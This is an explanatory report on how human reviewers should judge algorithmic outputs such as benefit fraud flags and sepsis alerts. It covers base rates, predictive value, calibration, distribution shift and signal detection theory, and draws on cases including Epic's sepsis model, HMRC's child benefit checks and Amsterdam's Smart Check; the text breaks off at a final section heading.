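# The competence people need to review algorithmic outputs before acting on them

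## What it means to review an algorithmic output

Hospitals, lenders, employers and public offices often use software to make a first assessment of a person and then ask an employee to check it. The software might flag a probable bleed on a brain scan, score a loan application or rank job candidates. An algorithmic output is any score, label, ranking, recommendation or text that the software produces about a case. The reviewer is the person who judges that output, before or after it takes effect, and can change the decision. An override is a decision to depart from the output.

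Benefit payments are a typical setting for reviewing algorithmic outputs. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and flags potential problems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines the advance, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). This referral is a check on one payment, and DWP told members of parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

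### An office with 10,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are incorrect. Incorrect claims may be honest mistakes. Blake notes that payment errors in SNAP include underpayments and are largely unintentional. A system checks all 10,000 claims and flags 670 as probably incorrect, and an official reviews each flag.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
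|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system finds 180 of the 200 incorrect claims, but it also raises 490 false alarms, so only about 27% of its flags are right (a share known as the predictive value). If the office treated every flag as a final decision, it would get 510 claims wrong (490 false alarms and 20 misses). If it had no system and paid every claim, it would get 200 wrong. Measured by the number of errors, the flags are useful only if someone separates the correct ones from the false alarms.

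Reviewing flagged claims, however skilfully, cannot recover the 20 missed ones, because they are among the 9,330 claims the official never sees. Someone would have to check unflagged claims too. DWP does something similar. It mixes a random control group in with the model's referrals and, by comparing the two, estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The invented system is about thirteen times as effective, so the official in the example has a better tool than some in real use.

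### Review and validation

Review means judging one output in one case. Validation means testing a system on many cases to learn how often, and for whom, it is wrong. The table above comes from validation. To fill it in, someone had to establish the truth about all the claims or a good sample of them. An official reviewing a single file can discover that this claimant reported their earnings correctly, but can't learn from that file that seven in ten of the system's flags are wrong.

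DWP's assessment shows how validating a model differs from reviewing one of its outputs. Analysts took the advances that the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025 and compared groups of claimants by how often the model referred their requests as high-risk and how often an employee then declined them. The model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but employees declined the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. Requests from some age groups were more likely to be referred than those from people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and decided to retrain it. No employee could have learned this from reviewing a single request. But the validation also depended on employees' reviews, because the analysts counted a referral as correct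 when an employee had declined the payment. If employees were too harsh on some group, the model's referrals for that group would have looked more accurate than they were.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns against skimping on validation just because a human will look at every case. One example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations to keep a system out of production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

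A strict reading of that advice might rule out the invented benefits system, because the official should reject 490 of its 670 flags. The harm from those false alarms depends on what a flag does. They take up some of the official's time if a flag only sends the file for review, but they also delay payment to 490 people with correct claims if a flag stops the money. At DWP, the median wait was one day longer for advances that the model flagged and an employee then approved.

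### Three layers of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They argue for at least three layers of oversight, so reviewing single outputs is one job among several. They apply these layers to several fields, including hiring and the reading of head scans.

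| Layer | Who sits there | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The hiring manager; the radiologist reporting on the scan | One case: the recording or image, the output, warning signs such as poor audio | Ignore, correct or override the output |
| Systemic | A technician; senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Many cases: error patterns, scores by subgroup, clusters of overrides, changes over time | Recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or suspend its use |
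| Compliance | Compliance officers; regulators and accreditation bodies | Reports from the other layers, audits, incident notifications | Stop the system, order retraining, withdraw approval |

In the hiring case, an imagined system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant for fit. Poor audio garbles the transcript, more so when English is not the applicant's first language, and this can lower the score. A hiring manager may notice one bad transcript and disregard the score. Only the technician, who has figures for all the applicants, can see that scores are shifting for a whole group. The compliance officer then judges whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment.

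The benefits official sits in the real-time layer. An analyst who compares flags with outcomes every month would belong to the systemic layer, and an internal auditor to the compliance layer. One person can hold more than one of these roles, and people in different roles have to talk to each other. Suppose the official rejects a flag and tells the analyst that this is the tenth false alarm of the month about seasonal workers. Besides helping the claimant, the official has given the analyst a reason to fix the system. Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight, however. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in the hiring case, they found a risk that neither of two formally designated people would take responsibility.

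### What counts as success

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, and they set out three increasingly demanding ways to do that.

The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if the benefits system crashes, or the government introduces a benefit it wasn't built for, officials go back to assessing claims by hand. They have to notice that this is necessary and remember how to do it.

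Error detection is more demanding, because the official must spot wrong outputs while the system is running normally and decide whether to override them. Success depends on how visible the errors are in the file, how well the official can recognise them, and what an override achieves.

Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the official has to accept correct outputs as well as reverse wrong ones. Suppose the official clears 400 of the 490 false alarms but also mistakenly clears 60 of the 180 incorrect claims the system flagged. The office then gets 170 claims wrong: 90 remaining false alarms, 60 mistaken clearances and the system's own 20 misses. That is fewer than the 510 errors from obeying every flag or the 200 from paying everyone. But the office also pays 80 incorrect claims, compared with 20 if it had obeyed every flag. Whether this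 trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to refuse a correct claim than to pay an incorrect one.

Even 170 would not establish synergy, because nobody has measured how the official would do on the same claims without flags. The EDPS checklist includes a periodic test of this kind. This precaution is sensible because EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better in combination among the common wrong assumptions about oversight.

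### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that together make an overseer effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A benefits official reviewing an algorithm's output needs all four for the review to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. An official who marks a claim as correct has no causal power if the payment stays frozen anyway. Sterz and colleagues call ineffective controls, such as a stop button that does not work, "pseudo-options". Organisations can create them without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but according to the EDPS,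 some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect, but an official who sees the word "incorrect" beside a claim, with no reason and no payslips attached, can only guess. Unusually, DWP does not show its employees the risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's transparency record for the system, lists "N/A" under required training. In effect, the employee judges the request afresh, as though there were no model. That should protect their independence, but it leaves them unable to recognise the model's characteristic mistakes.

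An official who has the authority and the information can still fail if they lack self-control, which is the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow it. By the sixtieth file of the afternoon, the official may be confirming flags without taking in the evidence. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep also makes the mind wander.

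A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected. An official whose real aim is to clear the backlog will confirm flags they could have seen were wrong. This happened between 2016 and 2019 in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported. Many employees processed its debt notices without proper review, which EDPS attributes partly to performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. American states may soon face similar pressure. Blake reports that most states with SNAP payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to cover part of the cost of benefits, and quotes a financial executive's warning that stricter verification could cut spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify.

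According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. An office that withholds the power to override a flag, or the documents needed to judge it, therefore cannot fairly blame the official for the errors that get through. The account is a conceptual analysis, and its definitions rely heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge and power is enough, because different jobs call for different levels. The four conditions help to diagnose why a review failed, but they don't provide an estimate of how many of the 490 false alarms a well-placed official would catch.

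### The parts of competence

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the four conditions because it already underlies them. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so a competent person is more likely to gain the necessary knowledge, keep control of their attention and use their power well. An official who can override flags but lacks competence will override the wrong ones. A reviewer's competence has five parts.

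- Knowledge of the field. For the official, this means benefit rules and the ordinary ways in which people's work and households change. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of the skills that researchers need when working with AI, found that domain expertise and oversight of outputs was the competency that studies reported most often. People without it may accept plausible but flawed outputs. A count of mentions does not measure how much expertise helps, but the reasoning carries over to benefit claims.
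- Knowledge of the system: what information it uses, what it does well and where it tends to fail. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded.
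- Statistical understanding. The official should know that a flag from this system is more often wrong than right, and what a confidence score beside it does and does not mean.
- Knowledge of the case, including facts that the system never had, such as a letter from an employer or the claimant's own explanation.
- Awareness of one's own biases, above all the habit of following an automated output too readily (automation bias). The EDPS checklist makes this a topic for training, alongside practice on known failures of the system.

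## What a system's error rate says about one case

The invented benefits system gets 510 of 10,000 claims wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. A flagged claim has a 73% chance of being wrongly flagged, but an official reviewing one could easily conclude from the error rate that the chance is 5%. The 5.1% is an average over all 10,000 claims, most of them correct and unflagged, while the official sees only the 670 that the system flagged. The official can get from one figure to the other with a little arithmetic, but first needs to know whether the 5.1% is believable.

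### Generalisation error

A system can be written as a function f that takes the facts of a case, X, and returns an output, f(X). Y is the truth about the case, such as whether the claim really is incorrect. A loss function L puts a cost on each combination of output and truth. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The generalisation error is the loss to expect on a new case from the population on which the office uses the system:

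R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

With the simple loss, R(f) is the probability that the system gets the next claim wrong. An office could choose a different loss, for example one that treats paying an incorrect claim as three times as bad as raising a false alarm. Obeying every flag then gives a total loss of 490 + 3 × 20 = 550, and paying every claim gives 3 × 200 = 600, so obeying the flags is slightly better. If paying an incorrect claim is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, paying every claim is better. Anyone who quotes a single error rate has already decided how bad each kind of mistake is, often without noticing.

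Nobody can calculate R(f) directly, because it concerns future claims. Analysts can only calculate R̂(f), the average loss on n cases where they know the truth, and hope that it is close to R(f).

### Training error and test error

The easiest cases to test a system on are its training data, the past claims that the developer used to build it, but testing on them underestimates its error rate on new claims. At the extreme, a system could store every past claim with its outcome and look the answer up. Its training error would be zero, but it would be useless on new claims. Real systems have a milder form of this problem because the developer adjusts them to fit the training claims, including patterns that arose by chance.

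The bias takes two lines to prove. Let f̂ be the candidate with the lowest average loss on the training data, and let f\* be the candidate with the lowest true error. By construction, R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f\*). Now average over all the training sets that the developer might have collected. Since f\* does not depend on the training data, its average training error equals its true error. And no candidate has a lower true error than f\*. So:

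E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f\*) ≤ E[R(f̂)]

On average, then, the chosen system's training error is no higher than its true error, and it is usually lower. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the remedy is to measure the error on a test set independent of the data used to fit the system. The benefits office might set aside 1,000 investigated claims, keep them from the developer, and run the finished system on them once.

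*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if developers try many models on the same test set and keep the best, that model's test error will understate its error on new cases, sometimes substantially. As with training error, the figure is too low because the model was selected for doing well on those particular cases. The reviewer can't detect this from the published figure and has to ask how often the developer used the test set.

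### How far off a test result can be

Even an honest test involves luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. For a fixed system, n independent test cases and a loss between 0 and 1:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of being misled that the office will tolerate, and solving for ε gives the margin that appears in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021):

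ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69. With 1,000 test cases, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4 percentage points. With 50 cases, it is √(3.69/100), or about 19 points.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test claims came from seasonal workers, and the system got 51 of the 1,000 wrong, including 5 of those 50. Its overall error rate is 5.1%, and the true rate is very probably below 10%. For seasonal workers the measured rate is 10%, but under Hoeffding's inequality the true rate could be anywhere up to 29%. That bound is loose because it has to hold for every kind of bounded loss. An exact calculation for simple right-or-wrong errors narrows the range to between about 3% and 22%. The system's error rate for seasonal workers could therefore still be lower than for everybody else, or four times as high. The overall rate doesn't help settle this, because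 950 of the 1,000 claims are about other people.

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. To know the error rate for seasonal workers as precisely as the overall rate, the office would need 1,000 of their claims. Comparing several systems also widens the margin. If the office tests 20 fixed candidates on the same 1,000 claims and wants all 20 margins to hold at once, it has to divide δ among them, and each margin grows from 4.3 points to 5.8.

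All this assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as future cases, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states explicitly. The formula does not account for a test set drawn from a different city or year than the future cases.

### From the error rate to the flag

Suppose the office has tested the system well and the figures are sound. The system catches 90% of incorrect claims (180 of 200), a share known as its sensitivity. It wrongly flags 5% of correct claims (490 of 9,800), which is its false positive rate. And 2% of all claims are incorrect, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines these into the predictive value:

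(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

People can do the same calculation in their heads using odds. Before the flag, the odds that a claim is incorrect are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The system is 18 times as likely to flag an incorrect claim as a correct one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 49, which is again 27%. The flag is strong evidence, but the probability is still low because almost all claims are correct.

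If the system's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same and only the base rate changes, the meaning of a flag changes completely.

| Incorrect claims per 10,000 | Incorrect claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite an example from Germany's public health institute. When a rapid Covid test has 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, a positive result is correct 2% of the time if 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and 82% of the time if 1,000 are. The share of false alerts from software that looks for bleeding in the brain also depends on how common the bleeding is among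 the patients scanned. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that 40 to 50% of alerts are false in unselected emergency patients and that the share is lower in high-risk patients.

The 27% is where the official starts, before opening the file. It describes flagged claims in general, and a payslip or a phone call can move it a long way in either direction. (Whether it is fair to start from a group figure at all is a separate, moral question.)

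### Whether professionals make this inference

People mostly misjudge what a system's error rate says about one case, at least when the figures come as percentages. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the predictive value of a screening mammogram at 70 to 80%, when it was 7.8%. In another study, half of a group of AIDS counsellors said that a low-risk client who tested positive was certain to have the virus. The usual mistake is to confuse the share of sick people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are sick. A benefits official makes the same mistake if they hear that a system catches 90% of incorrect claims and assume that each flagged claim is 90% likely to be incorrect.

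Recent results are not much better. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine, and asked how certain they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. On the prostate cancer problem, 80% of each group got it wrong. The researchers scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, not a significant difference. Specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, better than the −1.24 of junior physicians, but with only 19 seniors and specialists and 11 juniors, all from two hospitals, it would be unwise to rely on clinical experience to prevent these errors. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons also neglected base rates to some degree.

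Error rates are much easier to interpret as natural frequencies, which are counts that include the base rate, such as "of 670 flagged claims, 180 are incorrect". Percentages such as "90% of incorrect claims" and "5% of correct claims" refer to groups of very different sizes, which the reader then has to account for. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment on a bowel cancer test with a predictive value of about 5%. Twenty-four experienced physicians who received the information as percentages gave answers from 1% to 99%, while 16 of another 24 who received natural frequencies found the right answer. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved a mammogram problem stated in percentages, and 87% could solve such a problem after learning to translate percentages into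 counts. It also reports that the technique helps judges and lawyers understand DNA matches.

A third of the physicians who received natural frequencies still got the bowel cancer problem wrong, so the format doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The experiments also gave people every number they needed, whereas an official whose office has never measured the base rate can't do the calculation in any format. Still, printing "about 180 in every 670 flags are right" beside the flag would take almost no effort, and it seems the most promising change to try.

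### Calibration

Many systems give a score rather than a flag. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of claims scored 30% turn out to be incorrect. A reviewer can treat a calibrated score as a probability.

Developers more often advertise how well a system ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. But the AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If a developer divided every score by ten, the ranking and the AUROC wouldn't change, and a claim with a 60% chance of being incorrect would now show 6%.

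Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model's second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high the researchers set the alert threshold, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

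### Distribution shift

A system can pass a fair test and still fail later because the cases it handles no longer resemble those in the test, a problem called distribution shift. The mix of cases can change, as when a factory closes and people who have never claimed before apply all at once. The base rate can change. The link between the facts of a case and the correct answer can also change. For instance, the government might change the rules on savings so that a bank balance that used to suggest an incorrect claim is now allowed.

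Developers sometimes train a model on data with a higher base rate than the population it will score. Amsterdam trained Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers investigate people they already find suspicious. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose its scores were calibrated on training data split evenly between the two labels, and only the base rate then changed, to 7%. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives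 about 0.1 to 1, so the actual risk would be about 9%. This estimate is rough, since the 7% counts caseworkers' suspicions and not confirmed errors, but it indicates how far off such a threshold can be.

In internal tests, Smart Check looked about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. When the city ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged different groups than it had in testing. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected the excess flags by raising the threshold, but found it harder to explain why the wrongly flagged groups had changed. The city stopped the pilot that November.

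A system with the wrong base rate may also mislead the people who use it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of a model. One version of the model was built from balanced data and another from data with too many dengue cases. People who used the unbalanced version were worse at judging when to rely on it, and its bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With the balanced version, participants' reliance improved over time. This was a small online study of laypeople, but it suggests that a reviewer who doesn't know the base rate may not correct a system that has it wrong.

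### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of this kind is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which was released in 2018 and installed in hundreds of American hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so doctors had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

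It also missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. About 7% of the patients had sepsis, so an alert raised the probability from 7% to 12%, which nearly doubled the odds. A flag from the invented benefits system multiplies the odds by 18.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each determined who had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. The model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but a warning is most useful before then.

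*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came too late to be useful. The study scored the model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when it counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when it counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When it also excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered tests or treatment that pointed to sepsis, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage. A hospital that looked only at the 0.87 would not have known how much of the model's accuracy came from identifying patients whom staff were already treating.

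Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

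| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Patients without sepsis flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

A patient who scored 30 would have been well over the threshold in Michigan and under it at Emory. The base rate doesn't fully explain how reliable a flag is. Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet Michigan's flags were less reliable because the model falsely flagged four times the share of patients there. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model works better on sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than on sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complicated. A doctor who moved from Oregon to Michigan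 would have to trust the same product's flags half as much. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### Child benefit and the flights nobody took

A British case from 2025 looks more like the invented office. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, and one of the most common sources of error is people who keep claiming after they move abroad. HMRC looked for them in the Home Office's records of international travel. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot in 2024, followed by a first rollout from August 2025 in which HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries.

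HMRC suspended the payments at the start. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of the claimants, about 14,000 families, were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. At most 41% of the flags were right, and fewer if some of the remaining cases also turn out to be eligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts the number of families whose payments were wrongly suspended above 17,000.

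A predictive value of 41% would be better than the invented system's 27%, but it was a poor basis for stopping payments before checking. The travel records also had a fault that no calculation would reveal. The Detail reports that they included unused airline bookings, so a family who booked a holiday and cancelled it could look as if they had emigrated. An official who knew that could have asked for proof of residence first. HMRC began a second rollout in March 2026, with changes and closer control.

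### Questions a reviewer should be able to answer

A reviewer needs to know who a system was tested on and who was left out. Without a blood count, Epic's second sepsis model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

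An error rate measured before the rules changed, or before the office began using the system, may not reflect current conditions. Staff also change their behaviour once alerts appear. An office can keep checking a system's performance over time. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's performance every week for over five months and found no drift.

A system's error rate depends on what counts as a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis, and 11%, 7% or 6% of the flags were right, depending on the definition. The model ranked patients best under the strictest definition, with an AUROC of 0.94, but only 7% of its flags were right because only 1.2% of patients met that definition. For benefit claims, the error rate will differ depending on whether "incorrect" means that an official stopped the payment,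 that a full investigation found an error, or that a tribunal upheld the decision.

A system's overall performance can differ from its performance on cases like the one under review. The Boston model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits in the study were by people who went home again, and they are easier to rank below the seriously ill. Figures for groups with very few sepsis cases can be meaningless. Among 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics, only one met the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model, and the AUROC was 0.80. Under another definition, also with one case, it was 0.04.

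An official reviewing a seasonal worker's flagged claim would find it useful to know that the office tested the system on its own claims last spring, checked the results by full investigation, and found that 6 of the 40 seasonal workers the system flagged had an incorrect claim. Forty is a small sample, but the result gives the official reason to expect a false alarm and to look for the payslip that proves it. If the official knew only that the system is 95% accurate, they would have learned almost nothing about this flag.

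## Measuring how well reviewers catch wrong outputs

In the invented benefits system, 490 of the 670 flags are wrong. An official who knows this will expect most flags to be wrong, but still has to work out which ones. An office can measure how well the official tells wrong flags from correct ones and, separately, how readily they overturn a flag when in doubt.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people decide whether something is there, such as a tumour on a scan or a knife in a suitcase. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal is a wrong output, and each review has four possible results.

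| | Reviewer overturns the output | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here is the reviewer's mistake, not the system's. If the system flags a correct claim, the flag is a wrong output, and the official scores a hit by overturning it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

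Every file gives the official some evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong flags usually give more of it than right ones, but the two overlap. A wrong flag can look convincing if a payslip is missing, and a right one can look doubtful if the claimant has a good explanation. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for wrong outputs and another, equally wide, for right ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ (d-prime) as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the official can't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

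The criterion, c, is how much evidence the official demands before overturning an output. It is measured from the midpoint between the curves, so an official with a positive c needs more convincing. The two quantities determine how often the official overturns each kind of output:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

H is the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the official overturns. F is the false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that the official overturns. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%.

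In practice an office observes H and F and wants to know d′ and c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, gives the formulas for that direction:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a proportion back into a position on the curve.

### How the criterion changes the result

Suppose the official has a d′ of 1.5. At c = 0, the hit rate is Φ(0.75), or 77%, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−0.75), or 23%. The official overturns about 379 of the 490 wrong flags and 41 of the 180 right ones. At c = 0.75, the rates are 50% and 7%, so the official, whose ability to read a file hasn't changed, overturns only 245 wrong flags and 12 right ones.

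| Criterion | Wrong flags overturned (of 490) | Right flags overturned (of 180) | Claims the office gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 452 | 84 | 142 |
| 0 | 379 | 41 | 172 |
| 0.75 | 245 | 12 | 277 |

The last column includes the 20 incorrect claims that the system never flagged. An official can also make up for weaker discrimination with a better criterion. In the earlier example, the official who cleared 400 wrong flags and 60 right ones ended up with 170 errors, which requires a d′ of only about 1.3 with a criterion of about −0.2.

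The best criterion depends on how common wrong outputs are and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* expresses it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more typical the evidence must be of a wrong output than of a right one before the reviewer should act:

β\* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

P(right) and P(wrong) are the shares of outputs that are right and wrong. V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With two equally wide bell curves, the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β\*)/d′.

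If all mistakes are equally bad, β\* for flagged claims is 180/490, or 0.37, and the best criterion is −0.67, as in the first row of the table. Because most flags are wrong, the official should overturn one even when the evidence slightly suggests it is right. If paying an incorrect claim is three times as bad as refusing a correct one, β\* rises to 1.1 and the best criterion is about 0.06.

### Reviewing the unflagged claims

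The office might ask the same official to look through the 9,330 unflagged claims for the 20 the system missed. At c = 0, the official would find about 15 of them. They would also challenge about 2,110 correct claims, or 137 for every incorrect claim found. To find the same 15 while challenging only 1% of the correct claims, the official would need a d′ of about 3.1.

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion for these claims is about 4.1, and an official using it would overturn almost nothing. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a person helped by a system should use two different criteria, depending on the system's output for the case. The benefits official should need little evidence to overturn a flag but strong evidence to challenge a claim the system has passed.

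An office still has reason to check unflagged claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-assistance cases and compares checking only what AI flags with a combination of AI and ordinary review. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. If they correct only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with AI-only review and 24 with combined review. If they correct all of them, 21 and 27 do. Combined review at 60% therefore does better than AI-only review at 100%, because ordinary review can find errors in cases that the AI has not flagged. However, the simulation also assumes that 80% of flags are right, which makes reviewing them much easier than in the invented office.

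### People miss more when errors are rare

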